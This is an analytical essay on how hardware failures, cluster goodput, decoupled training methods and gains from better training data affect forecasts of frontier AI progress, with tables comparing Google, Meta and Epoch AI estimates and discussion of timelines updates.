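| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 960,000 | 1.38x |

The number of equivalent chips is the number of chips multiplied by goodput. The simulation shows no hard cap on the size of a training run, because every doubling of the number of chips still adds useful computation. But the last doubling adds 1.2 million chips and only 264,000 equivalent chips. Without elasticity, 2.4 million chips do the work of 432,000 equivalent chips.

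### Why the two analyses disagree

Google assumes one interruption per 8,760 chip-hours, 5.7 times Epoch AI's rate. Its cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every 3.5 minutes. At Epoch AI's rate, a cluster would need about 850,000 chips to fail that often.

Google's simulation also includes the time needed to reconfigure the cluster after a failure, which it puts at tens of seconds. The goodput figures imply that each failure stops the cluster for 60 to 86 seconds without elasticity and 19 to 29 seconds with it. For a cluster of a million chips, the two differences have these effects:

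| Failure rate per chip | Time lost to saving and repeated work | Time lost to 70-second stops |
|---|---|---|
| One per 50,000 hours (Epoch AI) | 6% | 28% |
| One per 8,760 hours (Google) | 14% | 69% |

The middle column assumes checkpoints are stored in GPU memory. Most of Epoch AI's conclusion would still hold if only the failure rate were raised to Google's. The stops matter more, and they take up over a quarter of the cluster's time even at Epoch AI's failure rate.

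The ceiling T/R makes all the estimates comparable. Epoch AI calculates its limits the same way, but divides by the time to save a checkpoint instead of the length of a stop.

| Hours between failures per chip | Delay | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.32 seconds, saving to GPU memory | 560 million |
| 50,000 | 2.5 seconds, saving to storage | 70 million |
| 50,000 | 5 minutes, loading from storage | 600,000 |
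| 50,000 | 10 minutes, Meta's full restart | 300,000 |
| 8,760 | 70 seconds, Google without elasticity | 450,000 |
| 8,760 | 25 seconds, Google with elasticity | 1.3 million |

Neither set of assumptions fits a real cluster well. Google chose its chip counts arbitrarily and describes its failure rate as aggressive. Its own TPU v4 machines fail only about once per 120,000 chip-hours, although that figure excludes software faults and other causes of interruption. Google's stops of tens of seconds are also shorter than Meta's ten-minute restarts. Google's failure rate is therefore probably too pessimistic and its recovery time too optimistic, at least for GPU clusters like Meta's.

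### Training in independent groups

Google's remedy for hardware failures is Decoupled DiLoCo, which divides training among independent groups of chips called learners. Each learner holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. A separate program, the synchronizer, merges the learners' parameters and runs on CPUs, which rarely fail.

Training works like this:

1. Each learner trains on its own text without waiting for the others. After every step, it reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since its last updates.
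2. The software divides the model's parameters into 24 fragments. The synchronizer merges one fragment per step, so each fragment gets an update every 24 steps.
3. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits for a quorum, the minimum number of learners that must respond. In most of Google's experiments, one was enough. If there is time to spare, it waits up to one more step for others to join.
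4. It compares each learner's version of the fragment with the last merged version, then combines the changes in a weighted average.
5. It sends the merged fragment back, and each learner replaces its own version while training continues.
6. A learner that has been away too long copies the model from a healthy learner, applies the updates it missed and rejoins.

The weight of each learner in the average is

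weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose a healthy learner completes 24 steps of a million tokens each. Its weight is its total tokens times its tokens per step, both in millions, or 24 × 1 = 24. A learner that was down half the time completes 12 such steps, so its weight is 12 × 1 = 12. A third learner has lost half its chips and completes 24 steps of half a million tokens each, so its weight is 12 × 0.5 = 6. The last two learners processed the same number of tokens, but the second gets more weight because its bigger batches give a less noisy estimate of the gradient.

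An ordinary average of the learners' changes would make the updates too small. The changes point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the average of eight changes of equal length is only about 35% (1/√8) as long as each one. Google therefore averages the directions and lengths separately for most of the model. In a test with 16 learners, this raised the average score on image questions from 28.2 to 33.6.

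A failure now stops one learner instead of the whole cluster, which greatly improves goodput:

| Chips | One group, elastic | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Eight learners on 1.2 million chips have the same goodput as a single group of 150,000 chips, because each learner is that size and fails as often. With 16 learners, the last doubling of the cluster gives a 1.85x gain instead of 1.38x.

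*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's summary of the research, compares 88% goodput with 27% for conventional training without elasticity on 1.2 million chips. Since Google already uses elastic training, the 58% goodput for elastic training is the fairer comparison.

### Does the model learn as well?

Higher goodput is worth little if the model learns less from each step. Google trained models with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens to check this, and obtained these average scores:

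| Training method | Simulated chips | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, elastic | No failures | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| 8 learners | No failures | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| One group, elastic | 1.2 million | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| 8 learners | 1.2 million | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The differences are small, and neither method is consistently better. Google also found that the two methods gave similar scores for a mixture-of-experts model and for dense models with up to 9 billion parameters. The results were more uneven after post-training, when the models trained with eight learners scored about 3 points lower on a knowledge test and 5 to 12 points higher on school arithmetic.

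Using 16 learners may reduce model quality. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model and 1.2 million simulated chips, moving from 8 to 16 learners lowered the average text score from 55.4 to 53.9 and the image score from 36.6 to 35.1. Google expects larger models and longer runs to reduce this gap.

The choice of quorum also affects both goodput and model quality. In a test on two generations of TPU, waiting for all eight learners gave a text score of 54.4, an image score of 37.6 and 84% goodput. Merging as soon as one learner responded raised goodput to 100% but lowered the scores to 51.4 and 25.7. Allowing a short extra wait raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%.

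A developer could accept a larger loss in learning efficiency on a larger cluster. At 150,000 chips, eight learners provide only 11% more useful computation than elastic training, so they would bring no benefit if they needed 11% more compute to reach the same quality. At 2.4 million chips, they provide twice as much useful computation as elastic training. Benchmark averages from small models are too noisy to rule out an 11% loss, but they make a twofold loss unlikely.

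### Tests on real clusters

Google simulated more than a million chips but ran its learning experiments on about a thousand. When a simulated chip failed, the software dropped the corresponding share of the real training batch. This tests how failures affect learning, but it can't show whether the network, the synchronizer and the control software would work on a million real chips.

Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization. The conventional method needs far more bandwidth than those links provide, so the comparison is weak evidence about speed inside one well-connected data centre. Douillard still considers tightly synchronized training highly effective for today's frontier models.

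Meta has tested a related idea at a much larger scale. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a copy of a model with several trillion parameters. The groups still combine their gradients at every step, but they can leave out a group that has failed. When the failed group returns, it copies the current model from the others and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which every group has the same parameters again.

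When engineers deliberately stopped one group, the others paused for about three minutes, then continued at full speed per GPU. The group's return delayed training by another 100 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues trace half of the three-minute pause to a bug and to equipment that smooths power use. With both problems fixed, they expect each failure to stop training for a total of about three minutes, and they calculate an effective training time of 80%, compared with 44% for a full restart. With the measured delays, the effective training time is about 72%.

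Meta ran this full-scale test only once, and briefly. To check the effect on learning, it trained much smaller models on 256 GPUs and found no lasting harm, even when three groups failed at once.

Failures are only one obstacle to larger runs. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, an essay on gwern.net, suggests that even if no GPUs broke, communication delays would prevent any gains from adding more than around a million.

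## What the cases imply for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress usually extend a growth rate, such as training compute rising 4x a year. A one-time drop in goodput delays progress by a fixed amount of time relative to the forecast, while a lower growth rate makes the delay longer every year. Most of the hardware losses in the earlier cases are one-time drops, but an end to the gains from better training data would lower the growth rate.

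| Case | Result | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Better corpora, 2019 to 2025 | 12x from data, 3.7x from models | Adds to the growth rate while gains continue |
| Code removed from the mixture | Ten times more data leaves 66% of reducible loss, not 35% | Slower growth in programming ability |
| Mixture chosen with small runs | About 1.4x to 1.5x | One-time gain |
| Repeated scarce text | Best number of passes from 3 to about 30 | Postpones a shortage |
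| Llama 3 | Less than 10% of time lost | One-time loss |
| ByteDance | As little as 3% of time lost | One-time gain of a few per cent |
| Meta's Prometheus | About 90 times fewer interruptions after a year | Delay for new hardware |
| Microsoft's new accelerators | Time in use up from 12% to 94% in four months | Delay for new hardware |
| Simulated clusters, 150,000 to 1.2 million chips | Elastic goodput down from 88% to 58% | Slower growth as clusters expand |

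If training compute grows 4x a year, eliminating every failure from a run like Llama 3's would be worth less than a month of that growth. A better data mixture that gives a 1.5x gain in compute efficiency would be worth three and a half months.

### Working out the delay

To convert a shortfall in compute into time, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

delay in years = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

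If goodput falls from 90% to 75%, a run's useful computation falls by a factor of 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. At 4x annual growth, this delays the developer by ln 1.2 ÷ ln 4 = 0.13 years, or 1.6 months. If goodput then stays at 75%, the delay remains 1.6 months.

For data, Patel and Han's experiment gives a combined gain of 1.57x a year from data and models, and 1.24x from models alone. If data gains stopped and model gains continued, the shortfall after five years would be

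(1.57 ÷ 1.24)⁵ = 3.3

Compute growth of 4x a year takes about ten months to make up a factor of 3.3. After only nine months, the stall would set progress back as much as the drop in goodput, and the setback would keep growing.

Training compute has lately grown by more than 4x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, effective compute after five years would be about 30,000 times today's if data gains continued and about 9,200 times if they stopped. The first figure is still 3.3 times the second, but with faster growth it takes less time to make up that difference.

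| Yearly growth in compute | Delay from lower goodput | Delay after five years without data gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6x | 2.3 months | 15 months |
| 4x | 1.6 months | 10 months |
| 5x | 1.4 months | 9 months |

The 2.6x row uses the recent growth in total AI computing capacity reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips, partly because runs have become longer, but it can't do so forever. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Without that contribution, growth of 5x a year would fall to 5^(2/3), or 2.9x, and both delays would be closer to those in the top row.

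### How far to trust the data figures

The factor of 3.3 is a rough estimate. Patel and Han give ranges of one standard deviation for their yearly gains, 1.49x to 1.65x for the combined gain and 1.19x to 1.29x for models. Pairing the low end of each range with the high end of the other gives a five-year shortfall of 2.1x to 5.1x.

The calculation also assumes that new model recipes would keep adding 1.24x a year, the gain measured in models trained on the 2019 corpus. With the newest corpus, the same recipes added only about 1.25x over six years, because the gains from data and recipes overlapped. If future recipes add equally little, the five-year shortfall is about 8x. It is also about 8x if the two gains are fully independent, since each year without data progress then means losing the full 1.51x.

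Scale could raise or lower the figure, because the gain from strict filtering probably shrinks in larger models while the gain from including code may grow.

Estimates from finished models imply a much larger loss. Suppose software progress is 3x a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, and data accounts for 65% of it on a logarithmic scale, as in Patel and Han's experiment. Five years without data gains would leave effective compute about 35 times lower than it would be with them. This figure is rough because it combines an estimate of software progress based on model loss with an estimate of data's share based on benchmarks.

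The small experiments therefore support the claim that a lasting stall in data would matter more than a single drop in goodput. They can't establish whether the loss at the frontier over five years would be 3x or 30x.

### When hardware slows the growth rate

If goodput keeps falling as clusters grow, useful computation grows more slowly than the number of chips. In Google's simulation of elastic training, a 16-fold increase in chips, from 150,000 to 2.4 million, multiplies useful computation by only 7.3. If a developer made that expansion over two years, useful computation would grow 2.7x a year instead of 4x. With 16 independent groups of chips, it would grow 3.7x a year.

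The real effect should be smaller, because developers also get more compute from faster chips and longer runs, and only adding chips to one job makes failures more frequent. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3x a year. Epoch measures capacity in H100 equivalents, so the number of physical chips has probably grown more slowly.

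New hardware can take months to become reliable. Meta needed about a year to bring down the failure rate on Prometheus, and Microsoft needed several months with its new accelerators. If total capacity grows 2.6x a year, chips delivered in the past six months make up 38% of it. A forecast that counts them as training compute on delivery could therefore greatly overstate available capacity, although new chips can run smaller jobs while engineers fix them.

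A constant six-month wait for new hardware to become reliable delays training compute by six months but doesn't change its growth rate. Growth slows only if each generation takes longer to become reliable than the last. If the wait lengthened by a month every year, annual growth would fall from 2.6x to 2.4x.

Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips. Epoch AI notes that a lull between generations may explain signs of slower growth in new capacity. A jump in deliveries could end that lull months before the new chips lead to larger training runs.

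Failures could also slow progress when each model helps to build the next. A run that takes three months at 90% goodput takes 3.6 months at 75%. If the next project can't start until the run ends, every generation adds another 18 days of delay. A developer could avoid the delay by training with less compute, but each model would be somewhat weaker.

### Data and reliability in published forecasts

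Epoch AI counts better data as part of algorithmic progress, together with better algorithms and training techniques. This is convenient for measuring past progress, but it hides the possibility that gains from data will run out while gains from algorithms continue. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms.

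Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of scaling to 2030 includes data as a separate limit, but covers only its quantity. The other three possible limits are electric power, chip production and the unavoidable delays in a run's computations. Epoch AI estimates that developers could have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion training tokens by 2030, counting images, video and repeated text. That would be enough for runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOPs.

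The forecast concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs are likely to be feasible by 2030, and that power is the first limit developers would reach. It predicts how much computation a run can perform, so it would stay the same if data quality stalled, even though the stall would affect how capable the resulting model is.

The forecast doesn't include hardware failure among its four limits. In the forecast, a run of that size would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3's, or 6 gigawatts. That would power about 3.2 million H100s, and at Llama 3's failure rate, one would fail about every minute. Newer chips use more power, so there would be fewer of them, but a job this large still couldn't stop completely after every failure.

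Even so, hardware failures would have a modest effect on the forecast. If the forecast implicitly assumes 90% goodput and the real figure is 40%, the run falls from 2 × 10²⁹ to about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, a factor of about 2. Epoch AI's range for power alone, with training spread across the United States, spans a factor of 100, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOPs.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI argues that growth in compute will slow because bigger projects take longer. Buying GPUs takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project.

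Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was adding to it at 2.2x a year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer projects would delay it to around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5x a year. Epoch AI's list of delays does not include getting new chips to train reliably, so the problems at Meta and Microsoft would add to its estimates.

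OpenAI's growth does not show this slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. A developer in this position can enlarge its biggest run by moving chips from other work. That could hide both a slowdown in construction and a fall in goodput for a year or two.

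### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines in November 2026 mainly because of evidence about research speed. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7x speed-up from AI (2^0.8) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

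One group of forecasters now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The simpler methods extrapolate trends in researchers' productivity, the share of tasks that AI automates, or the quality of AI's research judgement. None of these extrapolations has a separate term for training data or hardware failures.

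The group's fuller model uses effective compute, and better data presumably enters it as part of software progress. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described a change that makes the model simulate the training needed to put software improvements into use. This made very fast progress less likely in the model. Hardware failures could matter here because they lengthen each training run.

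Leaving out these terms doesn't necessarily bias the forecast. METR measured the pace Anthropic achieved, so its estimate already reflects whatever time Anthropic lost to broken chips and poor data. The forecast would be too fast only if those losses grew. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check what it covers.

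Other disagreements about this forecast are larger than the effect of losing a month or two of compute. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of tasks AI can complete in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such forecasts imply.

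### Automating data research and fault diagnosis

The work behind past improvements in data may be easy to automate. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that many of these improvements came from simple experiments in which researchers train models on different data and see which does better. An AI system could run many such experiments without a deep theory of why one corpus works better than another.

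The tests also take little compute, as Ai2's search for Olmo 3's web mixture showed. If automation doubled the speed of data progress, the gain over five years would be a factor of 3.3, the same size as the loss from a complete stall.

This has limits, because small tests sometimes lead researchers to choose the wrong corpus, and larger tests take more time and compute. Most of the public gains since 2019 came from choosing better pages from a limited stock, so faster research could exhaust these gains sooner. Continued progress would then depend on new sources or synthetic text.

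Automated fault diagnosis, for which Microsoft already uses AI agents, has a smaller maximum benefit. Raising goodput from 85% to 100% gives a one-time speedup of at most 1.18x. The potential gain is larger on clusters where goodput would otherwise fall steeply, and where AI could shorten the months it takes to get a new generation of chips running reliably.

### Would a shortage of data stop rapid progress?

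An essay on data bottlenecks from the research group Forethought argues that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at improving it further, with roughly the same chips. Better software lets a model learn the same things from less data, so the process doesn't depend on a growing supply of text.

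Data quality is a harder problem. Developers can now collect demonstrations from human experts or build practice tasks from existing software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist, which takes more thought and compute. New research methods also lack the thousands of tutorials and programs that models used to learn the old ones.

Forethought expects these problems to lengthen each step of progress by a similar proportion. For example, three steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months if each took 50% longer. The total rises by 10.5 months, but each step still takes half as long as the one before.

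The argument depends on the handicap staying the same size. If good data became twice as hard to produce at every step, the steps in this example would stop getting shorter. Forethought points out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which helps AI produce data above human level. This works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Forethought also considers data shortages a plausible obstacle in the period before AI can do AI research as well as people, because few records show how good researchers make decisions.

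A shortage of compute could matter more than a shortage of data. Forecasters often describe the returns to software research with a number r, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. Progress can keep accelerating if r is above 1. Forethought suggests that software progress might be half as fast if training runs stopped growing, since some improvements work better at larger scale. An r of 1.5 would then become 0.75, and the acceleration would fade.

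Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction is probably small because AI companies are likely to measure software progress every few months, before their runs have grown much. Epoch AI notes that the compute bottleneck may be weaker for progress that comes from better data. If most software progress has come from better data, a data shortage would slow progress more, but progress might also depend less on building larger clusters.

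### The share of progress from reinforcement learning

Much recent progress came after pretraining. Epoch AI's capability index for frontier models has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The difference of 8 points, or 57% of the 14, is a crude estimate of reasoning's contribution, because reasoning models also benefited from better pretraining.

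OpenAI's measurements suggest an even larger share for part of that period. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI, reports that its models' pretraining loss on a fixed set of text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

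*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Pretraining progress has since sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. A forecast that assumed reinforcement learning would supply nearly all future gains would have missed this change.

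The reason for the acceleration is unclear. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. That explanation doesn't separate the effects of data from those of model design. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so a larger share of code in the training mixture would lower the loss even if models improved little at other subjects. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suspects the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it.

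Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between data and algorithms. *The sample efficiency black hole* describes it as a way of producing synthetic data, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. On that view, a developer could run short of web text while its supply of useful training data kept growing.

Meta's higher goodput for Muse Wonder's reinforcement learning suggests that hardware failures may matter less in this stage. If developers move more compute into reinforcement learning, a given failure rate should slow their training less.

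### Indicators to watch

The following measurements would show whether data or hardware is changing the rate of progress:

- Goodput on the largest jobs, with idle spare chips counted as lost capacity. A fall each time the cluster doubles would be more worrying than a low but steady figure.
- The time between delivery of a new generation of chips and the first frontier model trained on it. Growth slows only if this gets longer.
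- The growth of training compute compared with total computing capacity. A persistent gap between 5x and 2.6x means that developers are lengthening runs or taking chips from other work, and both have limits.
- Data multipliers measured at several sizes, including runs close to the frontier.
- Pretraining loss on several fixed collections of text, together with the training mixture. A drop only on code could reflect a change of mixture.
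- The gain from reinforcement learning when the pretrained model stays the same, and the compute it took.
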